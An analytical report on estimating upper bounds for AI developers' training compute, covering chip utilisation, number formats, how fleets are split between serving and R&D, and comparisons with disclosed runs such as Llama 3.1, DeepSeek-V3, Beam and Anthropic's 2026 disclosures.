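A longer run adds less compute than this suggests if the actor's chip stock is growing. Suppose the stock grows steadily by a factor of 3.3 a year and every new chip joins the run. The last 100 days then provide 40% of the year's compute, so a year-long run is only 2.5 times as large as a run over those 100 days, compared with 3.65 times if the stock were fixed.

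For a run that may already have happened, the chips' installation dates set a firmer limit than economics.

### Where a run begins

Training programs regularly save a model's parameters to disk, and a developer can load them later and continue with other chips, data or methods. Readers made this point in the online discussion of *The longest training run*. People associated with the research group EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, according to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*.

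Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a large dataset, blurs the boundary more. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for a model made this way. That figure excludes the compute used for the original model, as well as discarded runs, retries and experiments.

If a rule limits the compute of each run separately, a developer could stay within it by splitting one long run into several short ones. A bound on a model's total training compute therefore has to cover every period in which the developer's chips could have been training the model. It also has to include the compute used to train any base model the developer got from someone else.

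### How much of the rated speed a run uses

Developers usually report utilisation as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU as tokens processed per second times the number of operations each token requires, divided by the chips' rated speed.

Published utilisation figures vary widely. *Dion3* (2026) calls 40% typical for H100s training very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 51% for a small model on just four H100s. Reflection reached only 21% when it trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Utilisation may be improving slowly. Across 22 models, Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though the 90% range includes no growth.

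Beam's 21% applies only to uninterrupted training. Two further losses reduce the figure for the whole run:

- After each restart the chips took time to get back to full speed, which lowered the average to 18%.
- Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that the final model kept. Failures and repeated steps took up most of the rest, and for 1.7 days Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

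Together these give about 14% of rated speed. The six-operations rule gives a similar result. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, it yields 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 13% of what the chips could have done at rated speed. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but assumed 40% of rated speed would have estimated 1.0×10^25 FLOP, which is three times too high and just over the EU threshold.

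### Where the speed goes

Reflection had to restart the run 103 times in about 20 days, or about once every five hours. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed. Much of this loss was avoidable, since a set of fixes raised the productive share of the time to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

Reflection also kept eight of the 72 chips in each rack out of the main job, partly as spares. An analyst who counted racks would have found 6,912 chips, 12.5% more than the run used.

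Software also affects how long chips wait for data. One routine in Beam's training software occupied so much of each chip that communication stalled, and replacing it shortened every step by 10%. Model size matters too. On Neurograf's four H100s, the mid-sized models reached about 50%, while the smallest and largest did considerably worse.

In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report using Nvidia's own software to train a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s, the same type of chip Beam used, at 1,060 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. That is 2.2 times Beam's speed during uninterrupted training and 3.7 times its average over the whole run. The comparison is not quite fair, because this was a speed test rather than a complete run and used 8-bit arithmetic, while Reflection used mostly 16-bit.

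In Nvidia's test, speed per chip fell only slightly as the cluster grew. It dropped by 2% between 4,096 and 12,288 chips when the batch grew with the cluster, and by 8% between 6,144 and 12,288 when the batch size stayed fixed. Software had a larger effect. On 1,024 chips, the new method trained a shortened version of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.55 times as fast as an existing method. Outsiders rarely know what software an actor uses, so an upper bound should assume the best available.

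Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests in which H100s reached 70–75% of their rated 16-bit speed on matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of training. A real run also has to move data and recover from failures, so it is very unlikely to exceed 75% of that speed.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has reported about 30% utilisation for a training run of its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, according to Cunningham. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026), which has many Huawei co-authors, reports 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 Ascend 910Cs, but only 19% for a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 384 of them. With the larger model, the chips spent 65% of each step computing, 31% waiting for communication and the rest idle. That measurement covers 21 steps, less than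 three minutes of training.

Blablová and Rahman describe utilisation on large Huawei clusters as historically poor, but the newer figures don't show a clear disadvantage. Beam is almost the same size as Huawei's larger model and reached 21% utilisation, though on 16 times as many chips.

Time lost to failures may be the bigger problem. For LongCat-2.0, Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation while the chips are doing productive work, and considers cases where they do so for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. The 33-day estimate implies about 60%, so the chips average roughly 19% of their rated speed over the whole run. If chips at Horinger also average 19%, the best estimate for a 100-day run there falls from 2.8×10^26 FLOP to about 1.3×10^26.

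An upper bound for Huawei's chips should still use the 75% ceiling. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 910C reaches about 80% of its rated speed in matrix tests. They take DeepSeek's finding that the chip had 60% of the H100's performance and apply it to the H100's rated speed. If DeepSeek meant the H100's measured speed, the 910C reached only 56–60% of its own rated speed.

The chips' speed ratings are also uncertain. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that Huawei sorts its Ascend 950 chips into many grades with different numbers of cores, so you can't determine a chip's speed from its name. Nvidia's ratings vary less, but Reflection uses 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for its version of the B300 chip, while Blablová and Rahman list 2,500 trillion.

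### Number formats

An H100's rated speed roughly doubles at 8 bits, so the bound also roughly doubles if the developer can train in 8-bit arithmetic, as Cunningham says DeepSeek does. One can't infer a model's training format from its release format. Reflection, for example, supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats for running Beam but trained it using mostly 16-bit numbers.

Huawei's 910C does not natively support the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses, though the Ascend 950 series does. A bound for Horinger's current chips should therefore use their 16-bit speed.

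A utilisation figure applies only to the number format whose rating was used to calculate it. The 1,060 trillion FLOP/s in Nvidia's test is 47% of the GB300's 16-bit rating but only about 24% of its 8-bit rating, so multiplying the 8-bit rating by 47% would mistakenly double the result. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measures utilisation against the 16-bit rating and states that its figures are not shares of the 8-bit rating.

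Switching to 8-bit rarely doubles the speed of a whole run, because the chips still have to wait for data. If they compute for 65% of each step, as in Huawei's larger test, doubling only the arithmetic speed makes the run about 1.5 times as fast. The gain may be somewhat larger, since shorter numbers also mean less data to move.

### Repeated arithmetic

When a model processes a batch in the forward pass, it produces intermediate results that the program needs again to calculate the corrections to the model's parameters. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the arithmetic from six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more for the same training.

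MFU excludes this extra work. Huawei repeated the computation for 47 of the 51 layers in its 505-billion-parameter model, so the chips were working at about 25% of their rated speed to achieve an MFU of 19%. Reflection didn't need repetition for Beam's pretraining, but it repeated the full forward pass during reinforcement learning on long texts.

An inspector who reads a chip's activity counters could therefore measure up to a third more arithmetic than one who calculates it from parameters and tokens, so a compute limit has to specify which count applies. The 75% ceiling covers all arithmetic, so a run that repeats every forward pass could use at most 56% of its chips' rated speed for useful training.

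### Which factor matters most

The table applies these ranges to 100,000 H100s. Each of the first three rows changes one factor and keeps the others at their middle values. The low value for utilisation is close to Beam's figure for the whole run.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days: 1.0×10^26 FLOP | 100 days: 3.4×10^26 | 365 days: 1.2×10^27 | 12 |
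| Utilisation | 15%: 1.3×10^26 FLOP | 40%: 3.4×10^26 | 75%: 6.4×10^26 | 5 |
| Number format | 16-bit: 3.4×10^26 FLOP | 16-bit: 3.4×10^26 | 8-bit: 6.8×10^26 | 2 |
| All three | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 3.4×10^26 | 4.7×10^27 | 120 |

Training time accounts for about half of the total spread on a logarithmic scale, utilisation for a third, and number format for the rest. Training time's share would be larger for an actor willing to train for three years.

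The highest figure, 4.7×10^27 FLOP, is probably out of reach, because it assumes a share of the 8-bit rating three times as high as Nvidia achieved in its own test. A more realistic ceiling is 75% of the 16-bit rating, whichever format the developer uses. None of the training speeds above exceeds this ceiling. Over a year it gives 2.3×10^27 FLOP, about seven times the middle value. An analyst who needs certainty should instead use the full 8-bit rating, which gives 6.2×10^27 FLOP.

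For most chip counts, the top of the range is about twice the bottom, compared with a factor of 12 for time. Learning when the chips entered service can therefore tighten a bound more than counting them more accurately.

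## How much of an actor's capacity goes into its largest run?

Every calculation so far has assumed that all available chips go to a single run. Companies rarely do this. They also use their chips to serve users, test ideas and train models they don't release. The largest final run, which produces a flagship model for release, gets only part of the capacity.

An owner's other computing work doesn't lower the capacity bound, because the owner can stop it. But that work makes a run near the bound less likely, and it is what the owner would have to give up to do one.

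### What the chips do the rest of the time

Besides the largest final run, a developer has four main uses for its chips:

- **Serving users**, also called inference. The chips run a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Demand rises and falls during the day, and the company needs enough chips for the busiest hours.
- **Experiments.** Researchers train small models, or train a large one briefly, to find out whether an idea works before they risk an expensive run on it.
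- **Data generation.** One model writes or grades examples for another to learn from.
- **Smaller models.** Most developers sell cheaper models alongside their best one. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, lists Opus 5.5 for complex work and Sonnet 5.5 for faster, cheaper tasks.

Outsiders can't count training runs by counting products, though. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards.

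The same H100 can do any of this work, but an hour spent on one use is lost to the others. Demand for experiments also grows as researchers get faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, illustrates this with a model in which software progress is proportional to two inputs:

**Labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If AI assistants double the effective labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the chips as well doubles the pace. A company whose researchers produce twice as many ideas therefore has a strong reason to find more chips to test them. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share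 below half after allowing for the extra research chips.

### Do most chips serve users?

OpenAI has around a billion users, but the public figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't suggest that most of their chips serve users. In the table, research and development (R&D) includes experiments and final training runs.

| Developer and period | Serving users | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | More than half |
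| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Less than half | More than half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third | More than half |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI and the last from Anthropic's share filing.

The OpenAI rows depend on how one counts the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's range puts these at up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. At the top of that range, serving would take 60% of the combined total if the 2025 split covers only OpenAI's fleet. So most of the chips running or developing OpenAI's models in 2025 may have been serving users, even though serving didn't take up most of the chips OpenAI controlled. A bound on OpenAI acting alone should start from the chips it controls.

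The claim is also harder to test for the world's chips as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the running capacity at the end of 2025. Companies use the rest for things like recommending advertisements and renting chips to other businesses. A large stock of chips in a country or a cloud company therefore doesn't imply a large research programme.

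### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses reported figures to split OpenAI's compute between R&D and serving. It adds that most of the 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and that the same is true of other AI developers.

This limits the share that final runs could have received. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. If 60% of that, about $4.1 billion, went to R&D, then all of the year's final runs together cost less than about $2 billion, and the largest cost less still. In 2025, R&D took about half of OpenAI's computing, so final runs would have received less than a quarter of the total if the same pattern held.

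These limits depend on what an analyst counts as a final run. A company may train a very large model, find it disappointing and never release it. An analyst might class that run as research in a breakdown like this one, but it would matter just as much to a regulator enforcing a limit on training compute.

A run that uses a small share of a company's computing for the year can still occupy most of the company's chips for a short time. If the fleet stays the same size all year, a run that uses 10% of the year's computing could occupy 37% of the chips for 100 days, or every chip for five weeks.

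### Anthropic's share filing

The most recent breakdown comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it (more than $4.45 billion) went to R&D, and the company estimates that less than a third (under $3 billion) went to serving customers.

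This is better evidence than press reports about OpenAI, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But it shows how money was divided rather than chips, and the two can differ considerably. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute bill rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. About half of this went to short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term contracts. If short-term computing cost 50% more per chip, it provided only about 40% of the capacity for half of the money. Any use that relied mainly on short-term chips would then account for a larger share of spending than of capacity.

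Analysts also can't work out the serving share from Anthropic's sales. Revenue was 1.72 times the compute bill in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second, but Sacra points out that the bill covers more than customer requests. The ratio would fall if Anthropic expanded its research or serving each customer became more expensive.

No comparable 2026 breakdown appears to be public for OpenAI, Google, Meta or the leading Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates only total compute for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, without separating research, training and serving. It is also uncertain what DeepMind's total should include, because some of its research may support Google's ordinary products.

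Anthropic's percentages may not hold for Chinese developers. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish their models' parameters, so other companies can serve the models on their own hardware, as American firms such as Fireworks already do with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Serving may therefore take a smaller share of these developers' own chips than their models' popularity suggests. But a developer with few chips may need most of them to keep its own service running.

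Older figures for the largest run's share of an actor's capacity soon go out of date because fleets grow so quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, compared with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

### One week of research computing

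In September 2026 Anthropic also published figures on how it divides its research computing, just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this division as one of three measurements that would let the public follow what developers are doing. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

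EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%. These categories may overlap because AI systems can do safety research, so about 82% to 88% of R&D compute went to neither.

That remainder matters most for a capacity bound. It could be thousands of small experiments or one enormous training run, and the two percentages would be the same. They also exclude the chips serving customers and can't be used to determine the size of the research fleet. A single week is a short sample, because large runs last for months and the week may have fallen between two of them.

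Anthropic expects the figures to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, and it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor them. Repeated measurements would be more useful than the first one, because a large final run should appear as a weeks-long jump in one category. But the categories would have to separate final runs from other R&D.

### Training that looks like serving

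Serving and training were fairly easy to tell apart when training was mostly pretraining. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because the model has to attempt a task before the program can score the result. A language model's attempt is a piece of text, which the chips generate in the same way as an answer to a customer.

How much of the arithmetic is generation depends on how many attempts the developer learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six:

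- If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, or 25%.
- If it keeps only one attempt in ten, and the attempts are equally long, the model spends 20 operations generating for every 6 spent on training. Generation is then 77% of the total.

The second case is close to the four-to-one ratio in INTELLECT-2, the distributed run described earlier.

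Generation takes an even larger share of the chips' time. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each one. Writing many texts at once lets them share each read, but the chips still usually reach a smaller fraction of their rated speed than in pretraining. If generation runs at 10% of rated speed and training at 40%, generation would take 57% of the chip time in the first case above, rather than 25%.

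Some reinforcement learning runs are already large. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4. OpenAI had reported using ten times as much compute for this stage as for o3's predecessor, o1. Redwood compared chip time and allowed for the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, so the o3 run probably involved fewer FLOP than GPT-4's pretraining. A run that consists mostly of generation will fall further below a capacity bound than a pretraining run that uses the same chips for the same time.

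Outsiders can't be sure from a building's power use and cooling whether its chips are generating text for customers or as part of a training run. Even a company's own accounts depend on how it classifies the work, since a model does the same thing whether it writes code for the company's researchers or for a customer.

### How quickly serving chips could join a run

Most AI chips can both train models and run them. To switch a group of servers to training, the owner has to redirect or refuse users' requests, load the training software, and copy over the model and data. When Reflection restarted its Beam run, it took about an hour to get back to nearly full speed, which gives a rough minimum for the switch. A first switch would take longer, probably hours or days if the cluster already has the right network and software.

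Three things can make it slower or reduce the gain:

A company may serve users from many smaller sites, partly to be near them. Those sites may lack the fast links that large pretraining runs normally use, and installing fibre can take months. The owner could train across slower links with a method like DiLoCo, or use the scattered chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the model. At that ratio, only a fifth of the compute would have to come from the chips that update the model, so an actor with half its chips in a well-connected cluster could use the other half almost anywhere.

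Some chips suit serving much better than training. Nvidia's H20, for example, has fast memory, which helps with generation, but is slow at arithmetic. A count in H100-equivalents already allows for the slower arithmetic, but not for the work of adapting training software to different chips, which could be considerable for a mixed fleet. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the rest to Google's and Nvidia's chips. A single run could still use the whole fleet if the different chips worked in separate groups or if some generated attempts for reinforcement learning.

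Anthropic may be unable to reassign the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude. Epoch AI estimates from payment data that these chips provided roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million of the revenue from these services that year, which implies total sales of roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. The share of total computing is lower because less than half of Anthropic's computing served users.

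OpenAI has even less claim to the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. It doesn't pay for them, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. An upper bound for OpenAI alone can exclude these chips if the contracts are clear, but a bound for the two companies acting together, perhaps under government orders, has to include them.

### What it would cost to stop serving

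Long-term contracts make it easier for a developer to redirect the chips it rents. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes obligations in the filing that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, it would still have the chips, many of which it had already committed to pay for.

At the end of September, Anthropic's obligations to customers amounted to $13.8 billion in contracted revenue it had yet to earn, less than one quarter's sales. Its commitments for computing and infrastructure were much larger, at about $895 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

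The main deterrent to suspending service is lost revenue. Third-quarter sales of $17 billion come to about $184 million a day, so a 100-day suspension would cost $18 billion. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, which would end as soon as the service did. Customers also might not come back. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time.

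Anthropic could survive the immediate loss, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It also kept operating in the first half of 2025 while spending about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. So a shortage of money would not prevent a 100-day run on the whole fleet.

If less than a third of Anthropic's capacity serves customers, a training run on all its chips would be less than 1.5 times as large as a run on only the chips that don't serve customers. This is approximate because it assumes that chips are divided in the same proportions as spending. With OpenAI's even split in 2025, stopping service to customers would double its largest run, from about 3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days on the R&D half of its end-of-2025 fleet to 5.9×10^27 on the whole fleet.

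A company would therefore probably move chips from experiments and smaller models first. Pausing that work would delay future products but wouldn't immediately turn away paying customers. Moving chips that serve customers would be more expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $5 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. Refusing the least profitable requests would cost less than this average suggests, so a company might slow its free service or raise prices before it stopped serving anyone.

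A developer can also rent more chips. If enough are available, a rich company can add a lot of capacity without taking chips away from customers or researchers. Anthropic, for example, bought $5 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter. A forecast of a company's next large run should allow for such rentals.

A commercial developer's R&D fleet is a reasonable starting estimate of the compute it would willingly commit to its largest run, though even that assumes an unusually long pause in experiments. An upper bound should also include serving chips, because a government that had taken control of a developer might care little about lost sales, and a company might accept them if it believed one run would put it far ahead of its competitors.

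## How far above disclosed training runs do the bounds lie?

The most direct test of a capacity bound is to compare it with training runs whose compute the developer has published. The bound-to-run ratio is an actor's capacity bound divided by the compute of one of its runs, so a ratio of 50 means that the run used 2% of the actor's capacity bound.

The ratio of a bound to a disclosed training run depends on the bound's assumptions. Every case below assumes that the actor uses its whole chip stock for 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, which gives 3.4×10^21 FLOP per H100e. Assuming a full year at 75% would make every ratio about seven times as high.

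### Runs with published figures

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in the first half of 2024 on about 16,000 H100s. It reported 3.8×10^25 FLOP and 30.8 million chip-hours, so the run lasted about 78 days and averaged 35% of the chips' rated speed.

Meta's chip stock at the time is harder to establish. In March 2024 the company announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, and said it aimed to have computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. The two clusters alone give a bound of 1.7×10^26 FLOP, about four times the run. If Meta had reached half its year-end target by the summer, which is a guess, the bound was 1.0×10^27 FLOP, or 27 times the run.

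DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which match the H100's computing speed but have slower connections between chips. It reported using 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on all 2,048 chips. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per active parameter per token, the run took 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek has not published its full inventory. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 of the much slower H20s. Together those chips are equivalent to about 24,000 H100e, which gives a ratio of 25. If DeepSeek had only the 2,048 chips it reported, the ratio would be 2.

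Reflection is one of the few developers to have published enough detail since then. Its 2026 report on Beam gives a ratio of 16, counting only the cluster that trained the model and the pretraining. Counting any other chips Reflection had would raise the ratio. Including the four weeks of reinforcement learning would lower it, to about 7 if the chips ran as fast as in pretraining.

Each ratio is the product of three factors:

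| Run | Chips in stock ÷ chips used | 100 days ÷ days used | 40% ÷ average speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 25 |
| Beam | 1.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 16 |

Meta and DeepSeek fell below their bounds mainly because they used a small share of their chips. Reflection used nearly all of its cluster, but for only three weeks and with many interruptions. The similar totals are therefore partly a coincidence, and those for Meta and DeepSeek depend on uncertain chip counts.

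A fourth case uses spending instead of chip counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic's computing bill grew from $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You, to a reported $2.5 billion in 2024. A growth curve fitted to both totals gives a rate of about $920 million a year at the start of 2024, or $250 million for 100 days. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–60 million, 100 days of spending was between 4 and 13 times the cost of the run. The ratio in chip-hours is about the same if the run's chips cost about as much per hour as the rest.

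### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic partly broke with the industry's secrecy about training compute on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released a similar record two weeks earlier.

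Kaplan added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, posted the same information that day and wrote that many of the models had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

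The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively but considered the subject too important to keep secret. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If so, OpenAI's and Google's models may not also fall below 10^26 FLOPs.

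Anthropic gave only an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, probably because that is the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. Training runs of 10^25 and 9×10^25 FLOP would both fall under this limit, so it gives only a minimum ratio between the bounds and Anthropic's runs.

### Turning a compute bill into FLOP

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per H100e-hour, the conversion goes as follows:

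1. $8.9 billion ÷ $2 gives 4.45 billion H100e-hours, or 1.6×10^13 seconds.
2. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, each second provides 3.96×10^14 FLOP.
3. The product is about 6.3×10^27 FLOP.

That is 63 times the 10^26 limit, but it covers 181 days, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ratios. Scaled to 100 days, the bill corresponds to 3.5×10^27 FLOP, and the minimum ratio is 35.

Epoch AI's count of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 leads to nearly the same result. Its central estimate of 1.19 million H100e gives 4.1×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and its 90% range gives 2.9×10^27 to 5.9×10^27. The minimum ratio is then 41, with a range of 29 to 59. The chip count is uncertain because it rests partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, and a competitor may not know the true figure.

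### Is $2 a reasonable price?

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800 when it calculated V3's training cost of $5.6 million. OpenAI's figures for 2025 support a similar price. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, while its fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100e. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged 0.9 million H100e, and the price was $2.03 an hour for each H100e. Epoch AI derived the fleet sizes from OpenAI's electrical power, so the result doesn't assume a rental price.

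Anthropic seems to have paid less. Press reports put its computing costs at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, which together fit the $8.9 billion in the filing. If Anthropic still had only its 1.19 million H100e from the end of 2025, the first-quarter bill comes to $1.17 per H100e-hour, and any growth in the fleet would lower that price. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for the fleet gives only $1.65.

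One possible reason is that Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which may cost less than Nvidia's for the same rated speed. Another is that Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet is too high. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, but by that estimate Anthropic ended the year with about 70% of OpenAI's capacity. Rapid growth late in the year or an overcount could explain the difference.

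Other evidence points to higher prices. Epoch AI reports that rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, which would raise $2 an hour to $2.60. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year and covers the 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Counting Colossus 1 alone, the price would be just over $6 per H100e-hour. The average would fall to $2 if the Colossus 2 part came to about 576,000 H100e, roughly half of what that site had in August. The deal began in May, so it affects only the end of the half-year.

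The half-year bill corresponds to 1.1×10^28 FLOP at $1.17 an hour and 4.9×10^27 FLOP at $2.60. Both are within a factor of two of the result at the assumed $2, so that price is good enough for a rough test.

### Which fleet trained these models?

The date of the fleet matters more than the price. A model Anthropic released in early 2026 was probably trained mostly in 2025, when the company had far fewer chips. Comparing that run with the 2026 fleet understates the share of Anthropic's capacity it used.

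| When the training took place | Anthropic's fleet (H100e) | 100-day bound (FLOP) | Ratio for a run below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 209,000 | 7×10^26 | More than 7 |
| Mid-2025 | 390,000–500,000 | 1.3–1.7×10^27 | More than 13–17 |
| End of 2025 | 1.19 million | 4.1×10^27 | More than 41 |

The upper end of the mid-2025 range is interpolated between the estimates for the two year-ends, assuming steady growth. The lower end is the average capacity Anthropic could have rented at $2 an hour with its reported 2025 compute bill of $6.8 billion. Epoch AI also cites a company projection of a $5.2 billion loss for 2025, before depreciation and similar items, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies total costs of about $9.7 billion, including salaries, so the compute bill can't have been much larger than reported unless the projection was badly wrong.

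For a typical Claude model of early 2026, "more than 13–17" is thus a fairer result than "more than 60", but it applies only to models below the limit of 10^26 FLOP. The word "most" leaves room for several released models above that limit, naturally including the largest. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on LessWrong, made this point in a reply to backslashN. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. By this reading, the models below the limit include some of the Opus series, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

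Anthropic's statement also leaves out its unreleased models. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three of these in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November. The November model has a lower pretraining loss than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model (0.225 compared with 0.237), and a higher score on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (186.3 compared with 179.4).

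A lower loss can come from more compute, better data or better methods, so an outsider can't infer the November run's size from the chart. Nesov guesses that the model benefits from new methods rather than greater size, but a run several times above 10^26 would fit the evidence equally well.

### How Nesov's estimate came out too high

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he revised the assumptions behind that number.

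His method works backwards to training compute from the cost of generating a token, which he estimates from the price customers pay and the developer's profit margin. He derives the number of active parameters from that cost and an assumption about how efficiently the serving chips work. He then multiplies the parameter count by an assumed number of training tokens per parameter to get the amount of training data, and applies the six-operations rule to the parameters and data to get compute.

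| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0×10^26 FLOP | 7.3×10^25 FLOP |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s needed | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The utilisation in the table applies to serving rather than training. If chips use less of their peak speed when generating text, each token costs more, so a given price and margin imply a smaller model. This method sets training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so estimated compute grows with the square of model size, which magnifies any error in model size. Reducing the parameters by 31% cuts the compute by a factor of 2.1, and also halving the tokens per parameter brings the total reduction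 to a factor of 4.2.

The number format doesn't change this product, but it does change how many chips the run needs. H100s are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a 16-bit run with a quarter of the compute of an 8-bit run still needs half as many H100s. Nesov had expected developers to train in 8-bit arithmetic partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, compared with the usual factor of two.

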